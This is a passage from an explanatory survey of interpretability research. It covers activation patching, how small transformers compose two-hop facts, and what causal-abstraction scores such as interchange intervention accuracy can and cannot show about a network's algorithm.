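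An answer that survives the ablation is harder to interpret in a model with parallel routes, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku with its shortcut from Dallas. Some components also become active only when another one fails, which makes the removed route look less important than it was. Researchers therefore need to measure the change in the answer's score and remove the routes both separately and together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) supports joint interventions. When two hypotheses differed about how sites interact, the mean squared difference between them was usually more than ten times larger on states that combined two interventions than on states from single patches.

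Donor states from real inputs help with the other worry. Shi's patches from sentences such as "This is about Japan" insert a vector that the model itself produced, with no feature at eight times its usual strength. Even then, the combination of that vector with the rest of the recipient's run may be new to the model. A further check is to measure how far the edited state lies from ordinary ones, which has to allow for how much states normally vary in each direction. In the two-number example, the edit has a length of only $\sqrt{2}$, less than the distance of 2 between the natural states, but it changes a number that never otherwise varies. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, includes such a measure and flags edited states that are unusually far from those in clean runs. A flag doesn't prove that an edit is unfaithful, because a faithful edit can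 also produce a slightly unfamiliar state.

Random edits of the same size test only whether the result depends on the edit's direction. If they also produce "Sacramento", the original edit shows very little. If they don't, the direction matters, but that is also true of the diagonal edit in the example. Random edits can't rule out a dormant route, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions will almost never line up with one. For a direction found by DAS, a better control is to repeat the entire search on a layer with random weights, as Makelov and colleagues did. If that search also succeeds, success in the trained layer is no evidence that the model had learned to use the direction found there.

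For the Dallas prompt, these checks suggest a gentler version of the original swap. Researchers would set the Texas features to zero instead of −2 times their normal activity, and insert the California features at their average strength in real questions about Californian cities. They would also remove the Texas features without inserting anything and record how much support "Austin" loses. If "Sacramento" were still the top answer after the swap, and "Austin" lost most of its support after the removal, it would be hard to argue that the edit had created the route it was meant to reveal.

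## Whether success on tested facts extends to untested ones

Even a flawless swap from Texas to California shows only how a model handles those two states. To conclude that it composes facts in general, one has to assume that the tested places are representative of the untested ones. This is hard to check in a commercial model, because outsiders don't know what its training text contained. A sentence about the capital of the state containing Reno, for example, might have appeared in it many times or never.

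Several groups have avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on invented facts. They write the training data themselves, so they know whether the model saw each fact on its own, inside a two-hop question, or both.

### New pairings and isolated facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, set up the design that most of this work follows. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations and gave each entity 20 random links to other entities, which made 40,000 single facts. Two facts form a two-hop question when the first ends with the entity that begins the second. They trained the eight-layer model on all 40,000 single facts, but its two-hop training questions used only 95% of them, the practised facts ("in-distribution" in the paper). The other 5%, the isolated facts ("out-of-distribution"), were never combined with another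 fact during training.

The researchers tested the model on two kinds of new question. One combined two practised facts in a pairing absent from the training data. The other combined two isolated facts, so answering it would require systematic composition.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model had fitted its training data almost perfectly but had never answered more than 9.2% of the new pairings correctly. When Wang and colleagues trained it for roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of them correctly, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. But it never learned to combine two isolated facts, even after 2 million steps.

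The number of entries the model has to store helps to explain both results. The training data contained 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop questions, so a model that memorised everything would need 313,600 entries. A model that composes needs only the single facts and a second copy, in its later layers, of each fact that serves as a second hop, which is at most 78,000 entries. Training included weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours the solution with fewer entries in the long run. But weight decay does not favour copying a fact that no two-hop training question uses, so the model learns the restricted table described earlier.

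Wang and colleagues also trained models to compare two entities, for example by age, and these models did generalise to isolated facts. A comparison needs two facts as well, but the model can look them up in parallel in the same layers, so one copy of each is enough. The difficulty arises when one lookup depends on the result of another.

### The second fact is the one that fails

Both facts were isolated in the harder test, so it couldn't show which hop was failing. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tested all four cases separately, with the same numbers of entities, relations and layers, and 3.5 million training steps.

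| First fact | Second fact | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Over 80% |
| Practised | Isolated | Near 0% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near 0% |

In the earlier example, a model that has seen "Reno is in Nevada" only on its own can still use that fact for the first step of a two-hop question. But it can't use "the capital of Nevada is Carson City" for the second step if it has seen that fact only on its own.

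In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) removed every training question that used any of a chosen set of facts as the second hop, but kept questions that used those facts as the first hop. The model failed on new questions that needed those facts as the second hop, and its performance on other questions didn't change. Facts that appeared more often as second hops also became usable sooner. In three-hop questions, only the first fact could be isolated.

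Ye and colleagues describe learning in three stages. The model memorises its training data, then handles new pairings of practised facts, and later handles questions with isolated facts in the first position. They call the success in this last stage "illusory". A transformer's hidden state at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so "Reno, state" produces the same state whether or not "capital" comes next. Training on single facts therefore shapes the state that two-hop questions use. When Ye and colleagues removed the single-fact versions of the practised facts from training, the model no longer succeeded with isolated facts in the first position. This success also appeared only in some mixes of facts, including one where 80% were practised but not one where half were.

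"Illusory" seems too strong a word for this, because the model does answer new questions by reusing something it learned elsewhere. But its success depends on an overlap between two kinds of training example, and no such overlap helps with the second hop.

The same limit appears in models trained on English text. For *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Marti and colleagues (2026) wrote English biographies of 100,000 invented people and gave each person a friend and an enemy. For some people, the training text included only plain biographies. A model could answer 97% of single-fact questions about them, but only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when a person's friend was born. Adding two-hop sentences about the other people raised accuracy on questions about those people to as much as 83%, but none of the nine ways tried of adding them helped with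 the first group. Memorization may account for a good deal of the 83%, since the added sentences could state the answers directly. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the model learned associations specific to each person.

### Why the later layers can't retrieve the fact

When the model answers a single-fact question, such as the capital of Nevada, its lower layers retrieve "Carson City" by layer 5, and the upper layers only turn this answer into an output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive "Nevada" and have to retrieve the capital. Training on the fact alone, however often, does not train the upper layers to retrieve it.

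*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* supports this explanation with three experiments. In the first, the researchers used a single matrix to predict the model's final hidden state from its state at layer 5. This worked almost perfectly on single facts, as it should if the upper layers only translate an answer into another format, but much less well on two-hop questions.

They then blocked attention in layers 6 to 8. On single facts, preventing the relation's position from attending to the entity had only a minor effect because the answer was already at the relation's position. On two-hop questions, preventing the second relation's position from attending to the position that held the bridge entity reduced accuracy almost to zero.

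In the third experiment, the researchers tried to repair the fault by giving layers 6 to 8 extra training on the isolated facts. They presented each fact as a pair of layer-5 states, one for the entity and one for the relation, and used no two-hop questions about these facts. Accuracy improved substantially in both cases where the model had been failing. This experiment provides the best evidence of the three because the extra training supplied exactly what, according to the explanation, the model was missing.

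### Successful patches in a model that fails on new facts

On two-hop questions from its training data, the same network eventually passed the patching test described earlier, which replaces the bridge entity's state with one from a single-fact question. Early in training, the patch usually made the answer wrong. Later the model still answered correctly, first when the inserted state came from a practised fact and then also when it came from an isolated one. These two improvements coincided with the model's success on new pairings and on isolated first facts. Adding random noise at the same place lowered accuracy, so the answers did depend on the state there.

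Ye and colleagues used a more demanding patch, in effect a three-value test, and counted only recombined answers as successes. Almost no patches succeeded while the model was still memorising. Once it had begun to generalise, patches succeeded mainly in the middle layers, at the position of the first relation.

Neither study was designed to test the argument from clean edits, but their results imply that patches can succeed on trained combinations even when the network fails completely on new ones. A researcher who patched only trained combinations in this kind of network would correctly find that it represents the bridge entity consistently and uses it to reach the answer. But it would be wrong to infer that the network can use whatever it knows about an entity as a second hop.

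More patches of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake, and even random sampling might not. If 95% of second hops are practised, 50 random trials should include two or three isolated ones, and it would be easy to blame those failures on imprecise edits. The swaps by Gurnee and colleagues failed in 30% to 46% of trials on commercial models, which is more than enough to hide a gap of this size. Researchers would have to choose isolated facts on purpose. (Formal accounts of causal abstraction have a similar limit, since a match between a network and an algorithm covers only the inputs over which it has been defined.)

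Reading the hidden states can't replace patching. In Ye and colleagues' model, the logit lens recovered the bridge entity for practised facts in 92% of cases during the memorisation stage, when patches showed that the model wasn't yet using it. In another experiment, they included the practised facts in the training data only inside two-hop questions, never on their own. At first the model could still name the bridge entities, but it lost this ability as it got better at the two-hop questions, so a useful bridge entity can also become unreadable.

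### Counting the copies

If a transformer has to learn each fact twice, it should run out of room sooner than one that learns each fact once. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tested this idea. Earlier research had found that a well-trained transformer can store about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. With $N$ people and $R$ relations between them, each answer takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so the storage needed is

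$$\text{each fact once: } NR\log_2 N \qquad \text{each fact twice: } 2NR\log_2 N \qquad \text{every two-hop answer: } NR^2\log_2 N.$$

For 1,000 people and 17 relations, these come to about 170,000, 340,000 and 2.9 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model would need roughly 85,000, 170,000 or 1.4 million parameters, not counting those needed to store people's names and other details.

Johnston and colleagues trained models with between 250,000 and 15 million parameters on up to 250,000 invented people. The second formula fitted the change in performance with model size far better than the other two. When the models wrote out the bridge entity before answering, the results were closer to the first formula. The method is indirect because it tests the storage limit and the proposed computation together. On single facts alone, the measured limit was about 1.6 bits rather than 2.

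Their models' mistakes support the same conclusion. Seven tests withheld either complete two-hop questions or every two-hop question containing a certain part, such as a first relation or a pairing of bridge entity and second relation. Without written steps, the models succeeded only in the tests that withheld complete questions. They failed even when the missing part belonged to the first hop, unlike the models in the other experiments. Differences in the training mix may explain this, since first-hop success was so sensitive to that mix in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

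Some of the smallest models never began to compose, and these generalised to none of the withheld questions. When each person had only four relations to other people, two-hop questions took up so much of the training that these models used their capacity to memorise individual answers. Composing would have given better results, but the models would first have had to lose answers they had already stored. Yet when Johnston and colleagues trained linear probes to find the bridge entity, the probes recovered it no more easily from the composing models than from the memorising ones.

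### Generalising by substitution

A model can also answer new two-hop questions by learning which parts of a question are interchangeable. Suppose its training data list the same capital and the same bird for "the state containing Dallas" and "the state containing Houston". The model can then treat the two phrases as equivalent. If the data also include the year for Houston's state, the model can give the same year for Dallas's.

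*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park et al., 2026) defines pattern matching as this kind of substitution. Two fragments count as equivalent if they lead to the same answer in at least $k$ shared contexts and never to different answers. The "coverage" of a training set is the set of all questions a learner can reach from it through such substitutions.

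In one study, models trained on random two-step functions never saw the single facts. Outside the coverage, their accuracy stayed at chance, 1 in 50. No learner could have done better, because the withheld questions there depended on random values that the training data never revealed. Inside the coverage, models learned a question sooner when more shared contexts supported it. They also developed similar hidden states for fragments with the same bridge entity, and interventions confirmed that these states affected the answer. A model can therefore develop a causally active bridge entity by substituting among familiar patterns, without being able to use a fact learned on its own.

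This way of learning needs a lot of data. Chang and colleagues prove that with $n$ possible tokens, the number of training questions needed to cover every new pairing grows roughly as

$$n^{\,2.5 - 0.5/k}.$$

The exponent is 2 if one shared context is enough evidence and approaches 2.5 as the model needs more of them. The measured exponent for the main model was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens requires nearly five times as much data. The exponent stayed close to 2.26 in models with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so the data requirement grew about as fast for larger models as for smaller ones.

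Substitution works worse when a question uses the same part twice, as in "Is Ann's teacher older than Ann?" Two pupils of the same teacher aren't interchangeable, because the answer also depends on the pupil's age. On tasks with this structure, models formed a different state for each combination of the bridge entity and the repeated part. One model eventually answered 96% of new questions without forming a common state for the bridge entity. An edit based on a single direction for "Ann's teacher" might well fail on such a model, so failed edits don't prove that a model can't handle new questions either.

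### Reusing the same layers

If the model fails because its later layers lack a copy of the fact, one remedy is to run the same layers again. A looped transformer does this by feeding the output of a block of layers back into the same block, so a fact that the block can retrieve on the first pass is also available on the second.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, the researchers made the top four layers of their model share weights with the bottom four. The bridge entity's state at layer 5 became very similar to its state at layer 1 when it appears as ordinary input, with a cosine similarity of 0.81, up from about 0. Accuracy rose from almost nothing to 97% when only the second fact was isolated, and to 84% when both were. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, the same type of model reached 79% and 66%, respectively. Elsewhere, the paper gives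 a lower figure of about 60% for symbolic questions with two isolated facts. Deeper looped models did better.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) also got looped models to combine isolated facts. A block of four layers failed completely when it ran once, had some success when it ran twice, and learned faster when it ran four times. The models learned to combine isolated facts long after they had mastered new pairings of practised facts.

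So the failure isn't a limit of neural networks in general, but looping may not let a model fully use facts it learns later. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 2,000 new facts to looped models that already answered two-hop questions well. The models could use a new fact as the first hop almost immediately. When the new fact came second, the models found the bridge entity but couldn't reach the answer without much more training or additional two-hop examples.

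The same study shows how much the training data matter. When the model was given extra two-hop questions that used each isolated fact in both positions, it did well within 300,000 steps, compared with about a million without them, though those facts were then no longer isolated. When the extra questions used the facts only as second hops, accuracy was also high, but the logit lens didn't show the bridge entity. The researchers call this "fake" grokking. The logit lens result is weak evidence by itself. Stronger evidence is that these models later memorised new facts but didn't learn to combine them with old ones.

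### A shortcut that patching exposed

In an early version of Kohli and colleagues' experiments, looped models trained on chains of up to 40 facts did well on chains of 80, which seemed to show remarkably deep reasoning. To follow the whole chain, the models would have had to complete several hops in a single layer.

To check this, the researchers replaced the hidden states of one 60-hop question, one at a time, with those from another 60-hop question. They measured how much each replacement reduced the right answer's lead over its closest rival. The large effects were concentrated in the last few relations of the question, so the model was mostly guessing the answer from how the question ended.

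The shortcut existed because several entities could lead to the same next one, so the last few relations of a chain could narrow the answer to a few entities, wherever the chain started. Kohli and colleagues rebuilt their data so that each relation matched all 200 entities one to one. The last few relations alone could then no longer rule out any entity as the answer. Models trained on the new data generalized far less. One that had learned chains of up to 16 facts could extend this to 24, with extra passes through its layers.

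The patching intervention gave evidence against compositional reasoning in a case where accuracy alone had been badly misleading. The result isn't quite conclusive by itself, because when different chains merge, even a model that follows every step can reach the same answer after an early change. But models could also handle only much shorter chains once the shortcut was gone, and the two findings together make a convincing case.

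### From small models to large ones

The models in these experiments differ from commercial ones in ways that could matter a great deal. Most are trained on random facts that are always worded the same way, with a separate token for each entity and relation. Real text mentions the capital of Texas in a wide range of contexts, many of which probably give a model practice at using it as a second hop. Ye and colleagues offer their findings only as preliminary guidance about large models, and Kohli and colleagues do not claim that their positive results carry over.

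There is limited evidence that size alone doesn't remove the problem. Ye and colleagues trained a larger network, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the same kind of invented facts, and it went through the same stages, although its accuracy on isolated first facts fluctuated. Karmim and colleagues increased their model from 124 million to 774 million parameters, and its accuracy on two-hop questions about people absent from the two-hop training data stayed near 1%. All of these models are much smaller than the commercial systems that now answer two-hop questions.

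Those systems can handle some unusual combinations, such as Greenblatt's questions about elements and ages at death, and the training text probably contained few of those pairings. But these questions resemble the easier test, which combines practised facts in new pairs, because elements and their atomic numbers appear together in many contexts. Fine-tuning large models on invented facts comes closer to the harder test.

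If commercial models do have restricted tables, the gaps should be in obscure facts that the training text stated once or twice and never used to draw further conclusions. Those facts are also the hardest to test with feature swaps.

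## What causal abstraction can and cannot certify

Someone who says that a network "finds the state, then its capital" is describing millions of numbers with a two-line algorithm. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a description is correct. Roughly, an algorithm describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the corresponding part of the network always have matching results. Researchers often report the percentage of edits on which the network and the algorithm agree. How strongly a score near 100% supports the claim that the network runs the algorithm depends on how the researchers matched the two, and on which edits and inputs they tried.

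### Matching an algorithm to a network

The algorithm for the Dallas question has three variables: the city $x$, the state $z = f(x)$ and the answer $y = g(z)$. To intervene on the algorithm, we set $z$ to some value and recompute whatever depends on it. If we set $z$ to California while $x$ stays Dallas, $y$ becomes Sacramento.

To make the same change in the network, we need an alignment map. It picks out part of a hidden state, such as a few neurons in layer 10 at the word "Dallas", and specifies which patterns there count as Texas and which as California. We don't need to search for the city or the answer, because the city is in the prompt and the answer is the model's most likely output.

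Let $N$ be the network, $A$ the algorithm and $\tau$ the translation from the network's states to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every input $x$ and every permitted intervention $i$,

$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big) = A_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

On the left, we edit the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the input and the edit first, then run the algorithm. The two results must match.

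Trained networks rarely meet this standard, so researchers count how often it holds across a set $P$ of patches. Each patch has a recipient $r$ and a donor $d$, which papers in this area usually call the base and source inputs. If $h_z$ is the part of the hidden state that the map assigns to $z$, the interchange intervention accuracy is

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(r,d)\in P} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N(r;\, h_z \leftarrow h_z(d)) = A(r;\, z \leftarrow f(d))\,\big].$$

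The bracket counts 1 if the patched network gives the answer that the algorithm gives after the matching change, and 0 otherwise. An invented network might produce these results on questions about capitals:

| Recipient (base) | Donor (source) | Algorithm's answer | Network's answer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Oakland | Sacramento | Sacramento | Yes |
| Oakland | Dallas | Austin | Austin | Yes |
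| Reno | Dallas | Austin | Austin | Yes |
| Dallas | Reno | Carson City | Austin | No |
| Dallas | Houston | Austin | Austin | Yes |

The IIA is 4/5, or 80%. But Dallas and Houston are in the same state, so that patch would count as a success even if it did nothing. With five cities in each of ten states, 4 of the 49 possible donors for any city share its state, so a patch that did nothing would score about 8%.

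A network that copies the donor's final answer would score 100%, because an algorithm with the capital as its middle variable makes the same predictions on these questions as the algorithm being tested. Only a patch like the three-value test can distinguish the two algorithms.

The aligned part of the network could also hold information from a step before the state. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence makes another true when the two differ by a single word. They found a hidden representation with 100% IIA for the relation between the two words, such as that being a dog entails being a mammal, but it contained the identities of the words and not the relation. Similarly, a site with a perfect score for "Texas" might contain only "Dallas",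 with both lookups still to come. One could check by making the same patch and asking who the city's mayor is, since a change in that answer too would mean that the site holds more than the state.

### Learning the map

Networks spread information over many neurons, so a map that gives each variable its own neurons will often fail. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show this with a tiny network that should output "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

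$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2.$$

The network outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. Suppose the recipient is $(0, 1)$ and the donor is $(1, 1)$. Giving the recipient the donor's first input should change the answer to "true". But if we copy only $h_1$, the sum is $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, and the network still outputs "false". This edit fails because the network keeps its two inputs separate along directions that each involve both neurons, rather than in separate neurons. If we rotate both hidden states back by 20 degrees, copy the first coordinate and then undo the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "true".

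DAS, the automated search mentioned earlier, learns such a rotation from examples. It rotates the recipient's and the donor's hidden states with a matrix $R$, copies the first $k$ coordinates from donor to recipient, rotates the result back and runs the remaining layers. It then adjusts $R$ to make the algorithm's answer more likely, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(r,d)} \log p_N\big(A(r;\, z \leftarrow f(d)) \;\big|\; r, \text{ patched using } R\big).$$

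The network's weights don't change. The researchers choose $k$ in advance and measure IIA on pairs they didn't use for training. The rotation may still work through a normally inactive route, as Makelov and colleagues found.

### A map that fits any algorithm

A rotation is a simple map, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires simplicity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves the task, given these assumptions:

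- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are easy to satisfy. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the assumption about different inputs.

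The map can fit anything. Suppose, for example, that a network answers questions about capitals by direct lookup and never computes a state. Each question has its own hidden state, so the map can use the hidden state to identify the question. It relabels the hidden state for Dallas as (Texas, Dallas) and the one for Oakland as (California, Oakland). Copying the first label from the Oakland run into the Dallas run gives (California, Dallas), a combination that no real question produces. The map can convert this pair back into any unused hidden state that makes the later layers output "Sacramento". If it does this for every pair, IIA is 100%, but the map supplied the link between California and Sacramento. The same method would fit an algorithm that finds the state's governor and then the city where the governor works.

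The theorem shows only that such a map exists. To find out whether researchers could learn one, Sutter and colleagues trained maps made of reversible neural networks. They used sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, and tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's only intermediate variable was the order of the names.

IIA reached 100% in models with random weights when the map was powerful enough. This result goes beyond the theorem, because a random network doesn't solve the task. The two smallest models never learned the task, and the algorithm fitted them less well after training than before.

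An algorithm for another task, comparing pairs of inputs, was harder to fit. It stored the first input as its intermediate variable and scored around 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the network seemed to contain the information.

### Three ways to constrain the map

Most researchers already limit themselves to linear maps such as rotations, and some evidence supports this choice. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, whereas the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability. Linear maps are also plausible because later layers can easily use information stored in linear form. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that nobody has yet found a causal variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly,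 although small recurrent networks do store some that way.

But this restriction assumes something about how networks store information, which is partly what researchers are trying to discover. It also doesn't remove the problem entirely. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, so Sutter and colleagues suggest that even these maps may learn some of the task themselves.

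Testing on held-out inputs seems more promising, provided that the inputs are different enough. The powerful maps did well on new sentences that reused names from training, but IIA was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common. For questions about capitals, researchers could train the map on 40 states and test it on the other ten. A map that had memorised capitals would have nothing stored for those ten, so success would have to come from the network. Even then, the network might be using a restricted table, because its own training could still have included those ten states.

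Researchers could also penalise complicated maps. The idea comes from an older debate about probes, which are small models trained to read information from hidden states. A powerful probe can learn the task itself, so researchers proposed measuring how well it memorises arbitrary labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or counting the bits needed to describe it. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate was never settled. Counting parameters would be a weak safeguard for small sets of facts, because even a simple map could have room to memorise them. Storing which of 50 capitals belongs to each of 50 states takes about $50 \times \log_2 50 \approx 282$ bits, while a single direction in a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 adjustable values.

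### What an abstraction must do to explain a computation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but don't conclude that causal abstraction is useless. On their definition, a system implements a computation if the computation is an abstraction of the system after some permitted renaming of its variables. They are willing to permit any renaming. Even a contrived renaming provides control, because it specifies what to change inside the network to get each result the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every true claim about implementation explains much.

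One of their examples is a circuit that takes two pairs of objects and outputs whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be 1 when the first and second pairs match, and let $c = [s_1 = s_2]$ be the answer. The circuit computes $s_1$, and it computes $c$ directly from all four objects, but it never computes $s_2$. But we can recover $s_2$ by checking whether $s_1$ and $c$ are equal. If we rename the circuit's variables accordingly, the obvious algorithm becomes an abstraction of it.

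But interventions on the renamed circuit are strange. To set $s_1$ to 0, we have to fix one component and also replace the rule by which another computes the answer. Many people would say that this circuit doesn't really use the obvious algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard attribute that reaction to our sense of what makes a good explanation.

They argue that a good explanation should help us predict behaviour we haven't observed. Researchers see only a small sample of what a system does, often want to know how it will behave after more training, and study tasks that rarely have sharp boundaries. Suppose a child can say whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. If the child really compares two judgments of sameness, the same ability should extend to arrows pointing up and down, as long as the child can tell them apart. If it doesn't,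 the child's internal state represents sameness only for a limited range of objects.

This standard is demanding, but it is the right one for two-hop questions. The algorithm "find the state, then its capital" may match a network on every state in the experiment and still fail to explain its behaviour if the network can't use a newly learned capital as a second hop. The networks trained on invented facts behaved this way. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that an algorithm is more likely to predict new cases when the map uses structures "native to how the system works". They have no general rule for identifying those structures, and expect that the right restrictions on maps may differ between tasks and between brains and artificial networks.

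### Several explanations for the same results

Even with a sensible map, more than one algorithm can fit. Some researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in a network, while others isolate a circuit (the part of the network that drives a behaviour) and then work out what it does. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes how Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that neither method is guaranteed to find a unique explanation, because several algorithms can fit one circuit and several circuits can fit one algorithm. Finding that an algorithm fits therefore doesn't rule out other algorithms, which need separate tests.

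An abstraction can also pass every test and still be wrong about the mechanism. Suppose every prompt in an experiment names the state along with the city, as in "the capital of the state containing Dallas, Texas". A network might ignore "Dallas" and copy "Texas". An algorithm that works out the state from the city would still match this network on every prompt, and after every patch to the part that holds the state. But if the prompt named Dallas, Georgia, the algorithm would predict "Austin" and the network would answer "Atlanta".

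The abstraction was wrong even about prompts in which the city and the state go together in the usual way, because the word "Texas" was producing the answer there, not the word "Dallas". Limiting the abstraction to those prompts would therefore not make it correct. The new prompt only exposed the mistake. More testing makes such mistakes less likely but cannot rule them out, since a network could match the algorithm on any finite set of inputs and depart from it on the next.

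A causal test can also become empty if an intervention counts only when it gives the predicted result. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, so when she tells Omar to set B to 5, she predicts that A won't change. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A by mistake. He keeps trying until A stays the same, and she declares that she was right. By this standard, she would have "confirmed" her theory even if B caused A.

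Jørgensen and colleagues prove a general version of this. No experiment can refute a causal model that fits the ordinary data if an action counts as a given intervention only when its result fits the model's prediction. To make a model testable, researchers need an independent rule for which action corresponds to which intervention.

DAS carries a similar risk. A researcher who searches for a patch that makes the model say "Sacramento", and then describes this patch as setting the state to California, has done much the same thing as Sofia. Held-out tests avoid this problem because the researcher has to fix the map before seeing the results.

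### Changing one site or two

Many experiments change only one site at a time. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* shows that such experiments can miss how two sites work together. Suppose that site A feeds site B through a linear connection, so that their values in a normal run satisfy $b = ma + c$. Let $a_0$ be A's value in the original run. If we patch A and let B recompute, the two values stay on the line $b = ma + c$. If we patch B, A stays at $a_0$. In both cases,

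$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c) = 0,$$

because one of the two factors is zero. We can therefore add any multiple of this product to a proposed mechanism without changing its predictions for any edit to a single site.

For instance, let $m = 1$, $c = 0$ and $a_0 = 1$. One mechanism produces the output $a + b$, and a rival produces $a + b + (a-1)(b-a)$.

| Edit | $(a, b)$ | Output of $a + b$ | Output of the rival |
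|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Set A to 3 | (3, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| Set B to 4 | (1, 4) | 5 | 5 |
| Set A to 3 and B to 4 | (3, 4) | 7 | 9 |

No number of edits to A alone or B alone could separate these two mechanisms, but a single edit to both does.

This bears directly on separate cues. Suppose that one site holds the state and another holds the relation "capital", and that neither affects the other. Then $m = 0$, and the hidden term is the plain product $(a - a_0)(b - b_0)$. Patching the state alone and the relation alone can't show whether the network adds two cues or responds to the combination. The paper's proposed test compares four outputs. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the output when A has the replacement value $u$ and B has the replacement value $v$, with 0 meaning that a site keeps its original value. The test measures

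$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0),$$

which is zero whenever the two sites make separate contributions that simply add up. The example of Ann, Bea, Tom and Sam relied on the same equation.

The number of terms that single-site edits can miss grows quickly with the number of sites. If the output can be any cubic polynomial in two sites' values, it has 10 coefficients. On linear connections, single-site edits determine only 7 combinations of these, so they miss 30.0% of the dimensions. With five sites, they determine 16 of 56 and miss 71.4%. These percentages apply only to idealised linear connections and cubic polynomials, and don't measure what patching misses in a real transformer. With some other connections, such as the softmax in attention, single-site edits miss no polynomial term. In the paper's runs on real language models, single-site patches always had some sensitivity to interactions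 within this class, but less than joint patches.

A test on the GPT-2 Small circuit that completes the sentences about Mary and John is reassuring. Some of the circuit's attention heads suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. The researchers replaced the outputs of one head of each kind, separately and together, and measured $T$. In the median run, the typical size of $T$ was 2.62% of the copying head's usual effect, so the two heads' contributions were almost additive. Individual combinations deviated more, by up to 17.4% in the median run. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small interaction, but a planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive, and the researchers treat the result as exploratory.

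The test also left out an important part of the circuit, the suppressing head's influence on what the copying head writes. The two heads are thought to cooperate this way, but the researchers blocked that influence by fixing the copying head's output. The result doesn't show whether two-hop lookups are additive.

### Finding where an interpretation holds

An IIA of 70% could mean that an algorithm is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right for most inputs and useless for the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, separate these possibilities by sorting the inputs. They link two inputs if patching gives the predicted result in both directions, then look for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

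One study tested the hypothesis that a small Gemma model, when asked to find who did what in a list, locates an item by its position. In lists of ten, the hypothesis worked well for the first three items and the last, but badly for those in between. A classifier that used the model's internal features then picked out new inputs on which the hypothesis had 98% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). On two-hop questions, the same method might separate those the model answers through the bridge entity from those it answers by direct lookup.

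High scores within a group can mislead, though. In another experiment, Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama 3.1 8B's hidden state that represents the language spoken in a city. Overall IIA on held-out cities was only 14.3%, but it was about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Cities in each group share a language, so swapping one's language for another's shouldn't change anything, and a patch with no effect would also score well. Like the patch from Houston to Dallas, these high scores are almost no evidence that the model uses the representation. Li and colleagues conclude that the representation they found did not capture language in general.

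Sampling error is easier to deal with. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives confidence intervals for scores such as IIA. In the simplest version, the number of randomly chosen patches needed for a margin of error $\varepsilon$, with a probability $\delta$ of being wrong, is

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

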